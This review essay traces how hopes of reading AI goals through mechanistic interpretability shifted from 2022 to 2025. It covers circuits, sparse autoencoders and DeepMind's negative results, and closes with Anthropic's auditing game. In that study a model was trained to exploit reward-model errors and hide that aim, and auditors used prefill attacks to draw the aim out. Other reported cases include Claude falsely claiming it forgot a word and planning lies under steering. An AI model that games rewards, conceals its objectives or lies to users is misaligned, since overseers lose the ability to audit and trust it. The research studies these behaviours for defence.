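# How hopes of finding AI systems' goals with mechanistic interpretability changed from 2022 to 2025

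## What did researchers hope to find inside AI models in 2022?

Mechanistic interpretability is the part of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by identifying its internal parts and how they interact. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes the full ambition as reverse engineering, which would produce a complete account of what the network computes, perhaps as explicit as pseudocode. Developers lack such an account because they do not write the network's rules. A training process adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs score well, and nobody chooses what the weights end up computing. That computation might include a learned goal, meaning an outcome that it steers towards, whether or not the developers intended it. In 2022 some safety researchers hoped that interpretability would let people read such goals,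 and even replace them.

### Features, circuits and superposition

When an image network processes a photograph, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations, one for each neuron in the layer. A feature is a direction in the activations that stands for one concept. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) gives the example of image classifiers, which reliably develop a feature for dog heads and, in the layers just before it, features for snouts, fur and eyes. The snout, fur and eye features and the connections that combine them into "dog head" form a circuit, a set of connected internal parts that carry out one identifiable computation.

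Neural networks appear to store more features than they have neurons, so single neurons respond to unrelated things. Researchers call this superposition, and it makes a network hard to read neuron by neuron. Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to store three features: snout, wheel and leaf. It can give them directions spaced 120 degrees apart, say (1, 0) for snout, (−0.5, 0.87) for wheel and (−0.5, −0.87) for leaf. To read a feature, a later layer multiplies each activation by the matching number in that feature's direction and adds up the results. A photograph with only a snout then gives 1 for snout and −0.5 for each of the others, and if the network treats negative readings as zero, only snout remains. A photograph with a snout and a wheel gives activations of (0.5, 0.87), and the readings for both drop to about 0.5. The arrangement therefore works well as long as the features seldom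 occur together, but the first neuron reacts to all three.

Watching what a model does may not reveal its goals. If one assistant aims to help its users and another aims for approval from whoever grades it, both will give helpful answers while the graders are watching. They would behave differently only in a situation where helping users and winning approval required different actions, and a capable model might recognise that such a situation was staged. Neel Nanda (2022), in *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, argued that even a deceptive model with flawless outputs may be easy to catch from its internals, because training gives it no feedback on how it represents its thoughts. He compared the model to a person whose mind is being read by sophisticated aliens and who has no idea how to think deceptive thoughts that the aliens' tools would miss. One reader replied under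 the list that the right comparison was with a group of mind-reading five-year-olds, whom an adult could probably fool.

### Four things that "finding" can mean

Claims about finding goals inside models cover results of very different difficulty. From easiest to hardest, they are:

1. Locating a concept. Researchers find the feature for lying, for example. The model may use it only to recognise lies in the text it reads.
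2. Recovering a goal that someone planted. One team trains a goal into a model, and other people try to find it. Somebody holds the answer, so there is a way to mark the attempt right or wrong.
3. Discovering an unknown goal. Nobody holds the answer. The researchers have to work out what the model steers towards, and then produce evidence that it really does.
4. Showing that no bad goal is present. This is a claim about the whole model in every situation it might meet. An empty-handed search supports it only if the searchers have good reason to think they would have seen the goal had it been there.

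### From image circuits to a circuit in GPT-2 Small

The circuits programme began with image networks. In the 2020 article "Zoom In", Chris Olah and colleagues proposed to study them from the bottom up, one feature and one circuit at a time, and compared the work to cell biology. Much of it concerned a single image classifier, InceptionV1. They also conjectured that the same features and circuits recur across different networks, which would let work on one model carry over to others. Working at such a small scale appealed to them because it allowed rigour. "Zoom In" points out that claims about a small enough circuit become questions of mathematical reasoning. It also concedes that such claims cover far less than the behaviour of the whole model, which is where a goal shows itself if the model has one.

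Two years later, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) applied the approach to a language model, GPT-2 Small, in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied a task called indirect object identification, in which the model should continue a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 Small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

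The team looked for the cause among GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads, the components that move information from one word's position to another's. Their main technique, path patching, works backwards from the output. The researchers ran the model on a normal sentence but replaced what one head sent along one route with what the same head had computed on a sentence with three unrelated names. If the preference for "Mary" fell sharply, that route mattered. They then used the same method to find which heads fed the ones they had just found, and continued back towards the input.

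The researchers found a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes, covering 1.1% of all pairs of head and word position. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. Others use that signal to turn attention away from both Johns. A last group, the name movers, attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. When the researchers tested the name movers on names in general, the copied name was among the model's five most likely next words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

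Wang and colleagues left much of the model's behavior on the task unexplained. Two heads push against the right answer, and the researchers could only speculate that these help the model hedge. Some "backup" heads take over the copying when the researchers disable the regular name movers, so testing the circuit changes it. The analysis also left out the model's other main component, the neuron layers between the attention layers. Disabling nearly any one of these layers did little harm, but disabling all except the first at once destroyed the ability, and the team left the reason to future work. Their explanation did better than a naive one on their own criteria, which include whether a circuit contains everything the model uses for the task, but it failed the hardest tests.

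To the team's knowledge, this was the most detailed account of a natural behaviour in a language model at the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still used the task as a test bed. The result is modest compared with the hope of reading a model's goals. The team chose a behaviour that everyone could already see, partly because a simple algorithm for it was available in advance. Researchers searching for an unknown goal have neither a visible behaviour nor a known algorithm to start from.

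### "Just Retarget the Search"

The alignment researcher John Wentworth (2022) proposed the most direct plan for applying such tools to goals in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment: Just Retarget the Search*. Researchers would find the model's internal concept for whatever people want it to pursue, such as the user's intention, and the internal process that searches for ways to reach a target. They would then rewire the search to aim at that concept. If this worked, it would eliminate the inner alignment problem, the risk that a model learns a goal other than the one its training was meant to instil. People would still have to choose a good target, which Wentworth considered a hard problem in its own right.

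The plan works only if the model contains a general search process that accepts different targets, the model represents the target people want, and tools can find both and connect them.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, questioned the assumption of a search process, calling it "a very specific claim about how intelligence works" and saying the arguments for it were weak. He also argued that search takes too much computation. A model that can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations cannot compare 10<sup>100</sup> plans. It might compare ten, or a million, but then most of the intelligence would lie in whatever proposed those plans, and changing the target of the final comparison would not change that part. Wentworth replied that Shah was picturing brute-force search. Practical search algorithms use heuristics, rules of thumb for which options look promising, and there are general methods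 for producing them. In a maze, for example, ignoring the walls gives straight-line distance as a heuristic, which works for any destination in the maze. Heuristics of this kind depend much more on the environment than on the goal, so they would still work if the goal changed.

Shah then distinguished two designs. In the first, the whole system is a single search with a single goal, and he saw no reason why training would not fill it with shortcuts specific to that goal. In the second, the system repeatedly calls a search routine on smaller problems, and the main alignment challenge is in the part that sets those problems. Wentworth had roughly the second design in mind and proposed retargeting only the outermost call, letting the system set its own subproblems. Shah granted that a trained model could be structured that way and that he had no very strong reason to expect the plan to fail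 on it. He still expected real systems to rely on skills tuned to their training, with search playing a minor role.

They disagreed about people along the same lines. Shah doubted that anyone could retarget an adult human, even with full access to the brain. Wentworth thought it was possible, and pointed to an acquaintance whose job had involved goals as varied as finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. He admitted that most people seldom use this flexibility and mostly run on habit. Another commenter brought up the chess engine Stockfish, which does search, but with heuristics that only help it win. Those heuristics, along with its tables of solved endgames, would be useless if its goal were to keep as many pawns as possible. Defenders answered that the dangerous systems would be the general ones. The exchange establishes that a retargetable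 model is possible, but whether training produces one is an empirical question, and nobody in the thread could point to a network where such a search had been found.

Wentworth was cautious about the second requirement, that the model represents the desired target. He relied on the natural abstractions hypothesis, roughly that different minds looking at the same world arrive at similar concepts. But he expected that engineers would have to compose the target from the model's concepts rather than find it ready-made, and he guessed that "user intention" would be easier to express than "human values". A commenter who liked the plan added that a concept may stop working in cases that training didn't cover, and that it may not exist yet early in training.

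The same commenter raised what looks like the most serious problem with the tools. Researchers usually find a concept by showing the model examples of it and seeing which neurons respond. They can't show the model its own intentions in a picture or a sentence, so a method good enough to locate concepts may be no help in discovering an unknown goal, which is what the plan requires.

Shah's other main objection was that retargeting cannot use the crude evidence that partly working tools provide. Debate, a proposed safety method in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, could use it. For instance, a debater could point out that its opponent's internals show it is thinking about making pathogens. Wentworth agreed that their disagreement depended on this point and on the doubt about search. Other readers suggested that if tools can read the target but not change it, developers could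 retrain the model until it shows the right one. Developers would then not need to edit the target directly, but they would still need to read it precisely. Wentworth's own fallback was that a model without a retargetable search might not be very dangerous. This is reassuring only if dangerous ability requires such a search, and Shah expected the systems that matter to do without one.

### Nanda's list and Segerie's attack on it

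Retargeting was one of many hopes. In March 2022, Nanda posted a list on the AI Alignment Forum of, by his count, 19 arguments for how interpretability could reduce the risk of catastrophe. Some are directly about goals, such as auditing a finished model for misalignment or checking it for deception. Others describe benefits that could help even if nobody ever found a goal, such as better-informed regulation, faster alignment research, or "microscope AI", in which people train a system and learn from its internals without ever deploying it. A small discussion group rated faster alignment research highest and auditing for deception second.

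Nanda thought auditing a model for deception was much less demanding than a full audit, since it might only require identifying the features and circuits in random parts of the model. Shah doubted that auditing a finished model would help much. He argued that the audit changes nothing if the model is safe, and that if it is dangerous, its developer will withhold it but a less careful developer will release something similar. He preferred to use interpretability tools during training, where they might prevent deception from arising. Nanda feared that this would make the tools unreliable, because training would favour models that evade them. A year later, Shah added that he had undersold audits, because a developer known to audit its models deeply gives its rivals less reason to race.

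In August 2023, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie published the broadest criticism, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, which responded to Nanda's list entry by entry. His general objection was that for almost any purpose on the list, some method that does not look inside the model would probably do better. He expected that if a lab announced it had caught a language model deceiving people, it would have done so mostly by prompting the model.

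Segerie could not see how understanding a circuit like the one for indirect objects would help anyone detect deception. He also thought it hopeless to list all of a model's features and pick out the dangerous ones, an idea known as enumerative safety, because a feature is not good or bad in itself. A feature that responds to guns may belong to a dangerous system or to one that spots dangerous guns. Superposition makes this harder because the inspector has to consider every direction in the activations, not just every neuron. Even with better tools, there may be no thought of deception in a model to find. Segerie quoted Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who broadly favours interpretability, on this problem. A factory cleaning robot has no plan for what it would do in a jungle. In the same way, a model that has never had a chance to seize power may have no plan to do so, but it might still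 act if the chance came.

Segerie was more positive about retargeting, which he called promising because researchers would not need to understand the entire model. He mentioned work that used steering vectors on a maze-solving network. These vectors are directions added to or subtracted from a model's activations to change its behaviour. He was unsure whether steering was more than a new form of prompting, or whether anyone could rely on it against a deceptive model.

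Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, replied that this was the wrong way to judge new science, since nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before understanding it. He thought interpretability was the best bet for a principled understanding of deep learning, but agreed that too many junior researchers were choosing it. Shah described his team's work at Google DeepMind as a bet on new capabilities that later safety methods could build on, and said he did not try to choose current projects by reasoning backwards from distant aims. Hubinger agreed that detecting deception with interpretability is very hard, but thought the alternatives were even harder.

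Ryan Greenblatt, also in the comments, thought mechanistic interpretability had to meet a very ambitious standard to be useful at all. Researchers would have to be able to pick a part of the model at random and explain nearly everything about it. He estimated that the full explanation of a model with a trillion parameters would run to at least 200,000 pages. He noted that existing explanations covered hand-picked parts and still did worse than much smaller models would.

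Ngo's defence is a good reason to do the research, but not to expect it to find goals. Segerie's point about features counts against inferring a model's goals from the concepts located inside it. He later became more hopeful, mainly because of sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to separate superposed features. But he still objected that a feature for sycophancy may be there only to recognise sycophancy. He also thought the 2022 circuit was still about the most interesting one anyone had found in a language model.

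### Superposition as the first obstacle

Olah's note of May 2023, three months before Segerie's critique, describes his Anthropic team's "north star", which is the hardest result on the scale. For safety, Olah wanted to be able to claim that "a model will never lie". Ordinary testing cannot support that claim, because it measures average performance on familiar inputs and the worry is about the worst case on unfamiliar ones. A complete list of a model's features might help justify the claim, since everything the model does would have to pass through them. He called the idea vague and highly speculative, with a significant chance of failure.

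The note also defends the slow, bottom-up approach, because someone looking for a particular concept can easily mistake something else for it. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to detect one property from a model's activations. It will report a "dog detector" in a layer that has only snouts, fur and eyes, because those features together predict a dog's head very well. Probing for a goal can produce the same kind of error.

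The circuits work faced two obstacles to a complete list of features: scale and superposition. Olah had some grounds for optimism about scale, because features in image networks often come in orderly families and AI systems might do part of the work, though people would then have to trust the AI doing the auditing. Superposition, in which features share neurons, also hides whatever larger structure language models have. Olah gave it priority because researchers had no list to check until they could separate those features, and by mid-2023 his team was concentrating on that problem.

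## What did sparse autoencoders find, and why did confidence in them fall?

The sparse autoencoder (SAE), the tool that made Segerie more hopeful, is a second network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. It learns the dictionary from the activations, without labelled examples. That matters for finding goals because someone looking for an unknown goal has no examples of it to label.

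### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers run the model on a large body of text and record its activations at one layer. The SAE then processes each recorded activation, x, in two steps. First, its encoder computes one number for every entry in the dictionary:

f<sub>i</sub> = max(0, w<sub>i</sub> · x + c<sub>i</sub>)

This is the kind of reading used in the two-neuron example of superposition, except that the SAE learns the weights w<sub>i</sub> and adds a learned constant c<sub>i</sub>. Together these numbers form a code for the activation. The decoder then multiplies each entry's direction, d<sub>i</sub>, by its number and adds up the results to rebuild the activation, with b as another learned constant:

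x̂ = b + f<sub>1</sub>d<sub>1</sub> + f<sub>2</sub>d<sub>2</sub> + …

Training adjusts the weights, constants and directions to lower a loss:

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f<sub>1</sub> + f<sub>2</sub> + …)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the numbers in the code, and λ sets how heavily it counts. (The formula assumes that every direction has length 1.)

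Without the penalty, training would not favour one accurate code over another, and a dictionary with more entries than neurons can rebuild the same activation in many ways. Take the three directions from the earlier example, (1, 0) for snout, (−0.5, 0.87) for wheel and (−0.5, −0.87) for leaf, and the activation (2, 0). The code (2, 0, 0) rebuilds it exactly. So does (3, 1, 1), because the wheel and leaf directions add up to (−1, 0) and cancel the extra unit of snout. With λ at 0.1 and no reconstruction error, the loss is 0.2 for the first code and 0.5 for the second, so training favours the code that contains only a snout.

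The penalty also makes SAEs of this type tend to underestimate how active a feature is. For example, the code (1.95, 0, 0) has a slightly lower loss than (2, 0, 0), because it reduces the penalty by more than it increases the error. If snouts and wheels often appear together, a fourth entry pointing along (0.5, 0.87) could represent the pair with a penalty of 0.1 instead of 0.2. The dictionary might then end up with a "snout and wheel" feature even if the model never processes the two as a unit.

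### From a one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton, Olah and colleagues (2023) tried the method on a very small language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion of the model's activations, and concentrated on one with 4,096. One of those features responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up only 0.13% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, but 81% of the tokens on which this feature is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. No single neuron matches this feature, and the closest one responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

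To find out whether such features were typical, one of the authors scored a sample of features and neurons without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he couldn't even guess what it represented. The median feature scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The sample had only 162 features and neurons, but features also did better in an automated test. Anthropic's model Claude read a description of each feature or neuron and predicted which tokens it made more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

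Bricken and colleagues also checked whether the features came only from the text, and not from the model, by training an SAE on a copy of the model with shuffled weights. Many of that SAE's features responded to a single token, and the team could make little sense of the others, so the original features do seem to reflect something the model learned. The team was less sure how much of the model they had explained. When they replaced the neurons' activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the layer provides. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues independently reached similar conclusions in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2024).

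A one-layer model is too simple to have goals worth worrying about. In May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was then offering to customers (*Scaling Monosemanticity*, 2024). They trained three SAEs on the model's middle layer, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. The best-known feature responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Russian and several other languages, and to photographs of it, although they had trained the SAE only on text.

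This time another model, Claude 3 Opus, did most of the judging, rating from 0 to 3 how well a feature's description fitted the text that activated it. The descriptions fitted well when the feature was strongly active and less well when it was weakly active. Randomly chosen features again scored better than randomly chosen neurons. These ratings measure whether the concept is present when the feature is active. Templeton and colleagues had more trouble measuring the reverse, whether the feature is active whenever the concept is present. Anyone who wants to use an inactive feature as evidence that a model is not deceiving people needs to know whether that feature is active whenever the model is deceiving them.

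The dictionaries were also far from complete. Their reconstructions left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained. In the largest SAE, 65% of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Sonnet could list every London borough, but the team found features for only about 60% of them. Rare concepts were the most likely to be missing, and the team estimated that a concept appearing once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working features. The team thought finding every feature in every layer would take much more computing power than training Sonnet had, and concluded that the field needed far more efficient methods. Olah's hope of ruling out lies with a complete list of features therefore already looked remote.

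### Features for deception and power-seeking

Templeton and colleagues tested what features do by fixing them at artificially high or low values while the model ran, a method called steering. When they set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest natural value, Claude identified itself as the bridge. Setting a feature for errors in code to a high value made Claude report an error in a correct program. When they set the same feature far below zero, Claude ignored a real bug and gave the output that the program would have produced without the bug. These results are good evidence that the features affect behaviour rather than merely accompanying certain topics.

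The researchers also looked for features that might matter for safety, mostly by giving the model a prompt about a topic and checking which features activated. They found features for manipulation, secrecy, treacherous turns, and biding one's time while hiding one's strength. Many of the texts that activated these features most strongly were about people. The feature for biding time activated on characters waiting years for revenge, and the feature for treacherous turns activated on a complaint about a company that brings in advertising once it dominates its market.

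When the team fixed the secrecy feature at five times its natural maximum, Claude planned in its reasoning scratchpad to lie to the user. In another test, they asked Claude to forget a word. Claude said it had, though a model of its design cannot do this. A feature for internal conflict was active just before that answer. When the team raised this feature to twice its maximum, Claude revealed the word and explained that it could not forget. Raising a feature for honesty also produced an accurate answer.

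The example of the forgotten word comes closest in the paper to catching a model in a deception, but the researchers already knew that the answer was false. A feature for dilemmas also reveals little about why Claude answered as it did. The secrecy experiment shows what researchers can force Claude to do, which does not mean that Claude would normally do it. The team gave the same warning about a feature for hatred.

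When Templeton and colleagues asked Claude about itself, with questions such as how it felt, one of the most active features represented an AI escaping human control and threatening humanity. They cautioned that this does not imply malicious goals, since the model might, for example, use the feature to explain that its training has made it harmless. They distinguished between "knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying", and considered it unsurprising that a model trained on many stories of betrayal and killer robots would represent such things.

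This work belongs at the first step of the four-step scale. The team located concepts and showed that some of them can influence what Claude writes. They did not show that Claude was steering towards deception or power. Their questions for later work included which features become active when someone probes Claude's goals and values, and they said they had not yet shown any feature to be useful for safety.

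### Google DeepMind's test of harmful intent

The usefulness of SAEs depended partly on how they compared with simpler tools, and Templeton and colleagues had made only a small comparison. For a few concepts, they took the few examples they had used to find a feature and computed a direction from the difference in activations, without using an SAE. They couldn't interpret these directions, and most failed to steer the model as expected. The team left open whether SAE features would keep their advantage if people had more examples, as they often do in practice.

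Google DeepMind's interpretability team had also invested heavily in SAEs, and in an earlier progress update it listed scaling them and studying their basic science as its two main goals. In March 2025 the team published a more demanding test in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025). The team reasoned that if SAEs were going to help with ambitious problems later, they should already make possible something that other methods could not easily do.

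The task was to tell from a model's activations whether a user wanted help with something harmful. A linear probe can use all the activations at a layer, while an SAE-based probe uses only one or a few SAE features. The team expected SAE-based probes to do better only on data unlike the training examples, because a probe limited to a few meaningful concepts should have less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns in its training set.

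The researchers trained the probes on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, using 4,046 examples. Some examples wrapped a harmful request in text meant to get past a model's safeguards, and others paired alarming text with instructions that made the request innocent. The out-of-distribution test used another 3,850 examples, with requests from other collections and kinds of wrapper that were not in the training data.

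They scored the probes by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen harmful request a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The linear probe reached about 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. Probes using a single SAE feature could not fit even the training set well. SAE probes using around 20 features fit the training set and did well on new examples of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar data, contrary to the prediction.

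Smith and colleagues suspected that the SAEs had been trained on too little conversation, so they trained them further on chat data, but this closed only about half the gap. They then trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations. Performance fell by only about 0.002 on familiar test data, but on unfamiliar data it fell by 0.048 with the original SAE and 0.039 after the extra training. The information that the SAE discarded therefore mattered considerably more for unfamiliar requests.

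### A broader comparison

A single task could have been a poor match for SAEs. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested them on 113 datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML. The topics ranged from the sport an athlete plays to whether one sentence follows logically from another. They used five standard ways of training a classifier as baselines. They also tested SAEs under conditions that might favour them: few examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data.

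Most of these comparisons tested whether someone who picks whichever method does best on validation data would gain from having SAE probes as an extra option. On average, they would not. With plenty of balanced data, this procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and overall performance fell slightly. SAE probes also did worse than ordinary logistic regression when the labels were noisy or the test data differed in distribution from the training data.

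A feature for "living room" shows one way that SAE probes can fail. On English sentences, it identified mentions of living rooms almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the test sentences into French, its score fell to 0.64, and the French phrase did not activate it at all. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", was too broad. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude did work across languages, but a description based on the texts that activate a feature can't show which relevant texts fail to activate it. An auditor who relied on a feature for deception could therefore miss deception that didn't activate it.

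Kantamneni and colleagues found that earlier, more favourable results could depend on comparing SAE probes with weak baselines. SAE probes that used only the last token of a text beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. In a test on 60 datasets, that figure rose to 19.6% when SAE probes could use the strongest activation anywhere in the text. It fell to 8.7% when the baseline probes could also use the whole text. Among eight SAE designs released between 2023 and 2024, newer ones tended to perform slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

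The two studies support each other, though they are not fully independent. Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both, and both relied mainly on Gemma 2 9B. Kantamneni and colleagues chose their layer because the baselines did best there. That could put SAE probes at a disadvantage, since an ordinary probe can combine many weak signals while a sparse one depends on the concept appearing in a few features at that layer. The choice of layer seems unlikely to explain all of the results.

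### What the failures say about finding goals

Smith and colleagues offered several explanations for their result and suspected that more than one was true. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts. In that case, even a perfect SAE would give a sparse probe too little information, which would be a fundamental problem for anyone hoping to find such things in a short list of features. The SAE may also have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some, and better training could help with that. Finally, the SAE may have features for accidental patterns in the data, which a sparse probe can use as easily as meaningful ones. The team was no longer sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data.

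SAEs did prove useful for inspecting the datasets. In an early version of the experiment, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers then found that only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected this and other flaws before the final comparison, so the linear probes benefited from what the SAE had revealed. Kantamneni and colleagues also found errors in a well-known collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A feature that responded to bad grammar often didn't match the labels, and when three language models judged 1,000 of the sentences, their majority vote contradicted 25% of the labels. An ordinary classifier could expose the same errors, but SAE features come with ready-made descriptions and can reveal several separate problems at once. These descriptions can suggest hypotheses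 to test when a researcher doesn't know what is wrong.

This use is closer to the search for an unknown goal than classification is. Both studies gave the linear probe labelled examples of what it had to detect, which an auditor looking for an unknown goal would not have. The SAEs' loss to the probe is therefore only indirect evidence about whether they could help in that search. DeepMind's test also concerned the user's intent, as expressed in the text given to Gemma, so even a perfect detector would not have revealed anything about any goals Gemma itself had.

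The results still count against SAEs as a tool for finding goals. An auditor would depend on the same dictionaries, with the same gaps and misleading descriptions, and would have no labels for spotting the mistakes. Researchers cannot measure these faults directly, because nobody has a list of a large language model's true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still describes this as a critical challenge.

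Smith and colleagues said that their probing results alone would not have changed their plans. But other groups had reported disappointing results when they used SAEs to steer models or remove dangerous knowledge from them, and clear successes against good baselines were rare and mostly in niche settings. The team argued that if SAEs were the breakthrough many had hoped for, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they outperformed other methods. They made fundamental SAE research a lower priority and speculated that the field had invested too much in it. They kept SAEs as a tool for exploring puzzling behaviour, saw some promise in using them to audit models, and planned other work, including studying models deliberately trained to deceive.

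## Did any method find a model's hidden goal?

To test whether a method can find goals, researchers need a model whose goal somebody already knows. They can use a model organism, which is a model deliberately trained to have a known flaw. In March 2025, the same month as DeepMind's negative results, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, described a model organism built at Anthropic. Four teams carried out an alignment audit, an investigation into whether a model has undesired objectives, without knowing what the model had learned.

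### Planting the goal

Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second network that imitates human judgements and scores the chatbot's answers. If the reward model makes systematic errors and the chatbot has information about them, training might teach the chatbot to aim for high scores instead of good answers. Marks and colleagues deliberately produced this problem in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They invented 52 errors, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, whatever the dish. They trained Haiku on AI-written articles, memos and abstracts that described the errors as real, then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of them. They also trained it to resist questions designed to make it admit what it was doing.

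This training could have produced 47 separate habits and no general aim. The researchers therefore tested the model on the five errors they had held back, and found that it now exploited those much more often too. In another test, they gave it several news articles, one of which reported a new error, such as that reward models score answers higher for including unnecessary blocks of code. They then asked about a different article. The model tended to follow the new preference in its answer, and did so more often than when the article attributed the preference to another group, such as mathematicians. Versions of the model that had never seen the invented documents did this much less.

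These tests are good evidence of a general aim, but the evidence is behavioural. Marks and colleagues say a model has an objective if its behaviour is consistent with pursuing it across many settings, including new ones. Their definition doesn't require the model to represent the objective internally.

### Why three teams succeeded and one failed

The teams had to explain why the model ended poems with a verse about the poem itself, and list other behaviours with the same cause. To succeed, a team had to name the reward-model errors as the cause and identify more than 90% of them. Three teams received the model's weights and samples of its training data. About one in 10,000 of the main sample's 4.5 million text sequences came from the invented documents, and finding those sequences was the decisive step.

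| Team | Access | Route to the documents | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, data, SAEs | An SAE feature for reward-model errors | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, data, SAEs | SAEs and questioning, then a similar feature | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and data, no SAEs | Questioning, then a keyword search | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation only | Never found them | More than 70 |

Team 1 succeeded because one researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and looked through almost 200 of the most active SAE features. Team 3 used prefill attacks, in which the auditor writes the start of the model's answer and lets the model continue. When the opening was a fake private note about what not to mention, the model sometimes mentioned reward models and a fictional Oxford study of their errors. The team was about to search the data for those terms when it found the documents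 through an invented name that happened to recur in them.

Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours. Without the data, it couldn't rule out the simplest explanation, that someone had directly trained the model to do each odd thing. The team could still have solved the task, because Team 3's questioning had brought up the Oxford study, and the model would describe all 52 errors when asked about the study.

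The audit recovered a planted goal, which is the second step of the scale. The case was unusually easy because documents in the training data described the goal. A goal that emerged during ordinary training might not be described in any text.

### What the SAEs added

Marks and colleagues first thought Team 1 had extracted information the model had learned but would not disclose. They later entered the same sentence into a semantic search, which ranks documents by similarity of meaning, and one of the invented documents ranked 20th. The search used a small, unrelated language model and nothing from inside Haiku, so Team 1's feature might have been responding only to a similarity between the prompt and the documents.

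SAEs did better when the auditor started from an example of the behaviour. Searching the data with a chocolate-filled recipe would mostly turn up other recipes, but the SAE features active on such examples included some for reward-model errors. Two of these features were also active on more than 90% of the markers that open the assistant's turn in ordinary conversations. However, the researchers already knew the hidden goal when they ran these comparisons, and they had noticed one of the features at that marker before they checked it systematically. Steering with the features also gave confusing results, sometimes making a behaviour less likely when it should have become more likely. The team concluded that interpretability could help with audits in principle, but that more blind tests were needed to confirm its practical value.

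Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model using Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The goal was harder to expose in their version. One technique was to ask the model to complete a text about the assistant instead of answering as the assistant. This had exposed the goal in 11.4% of samples from Haiku, but it almost never worked on the Llama version after that model was trained to conceal the goal.

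Sheshadri and colleagues then tried an SAE that other researchers had trained on the original Llama model, which had not been trained on the invented documents. One of the 20 features most active at the assistant marker also responded when the model exploited an error, whether by recommending a film or by quoting a country's population. It was active on the invented documents too, which suggests that the model had connected the behaviours to what it had read. But in the original Llama, the same feature responded mainly to chemistry and other technical subjects, so its usual description would not have led anyone to the goal. They did not run a blind audit and were unsure whether the feature would have helped in one. Locating a representation associated with a planted goal is closer to the first step than the second.

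### Tracing how a feature affects an answer

Finding a suspicious feature leaves open how it influences the model's answers. An attribution graph is a diagram of which features influenced which others, and the output, on one prompt. Anthropic researchers introduced the method in March 2025 in *Circuit Tracing*. Lindsey and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku in a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They build a graph as follows:

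1. They replace the model's neuron layers with a network similar to an SAE, which reproduces those layers' outputs using a small number of features. They copy the model's attention pattern for the prompt and add corrections wherever the replacement's results differ from the original's.
2. They trace the influence of each feature on later ones. With attention held fixed, this is a matter of multiplication: a feature with an activation of 3 and a connection of strength 0.5 adds 1.5 to the next feature's input.
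3. They prune the features and connections that contribute little to the output, and group related features together.
4. They return to the original model, suppress or strengthen a group of features, and check whether the output changes as expected.

In one example, Haiku had to write the second line of a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". Features for "rabbit" were active before it began writing, and the line ended with that word. When the researchers suppressed those features, the line ended with "habit" instead. This reaches the third step in a small way, because nobody had planted the target and the intervention showed that it guided the writing, although the target lasted for only one line.

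Lindsey and colleagues also examined the model from the auditing game. They found features for reward-model errors at the assistant marker and traced their influence on odd behaviours, such as the extra verse in poems. Suppressing the features could remove the behaviour. This gave clear causal evidence, which the earlier steering experiments had not, and suggested that training had built the goal into the model's representation of the assistant. The researchers already knew the goal, so they had explained part of how a planted goal works rather than discovered one.

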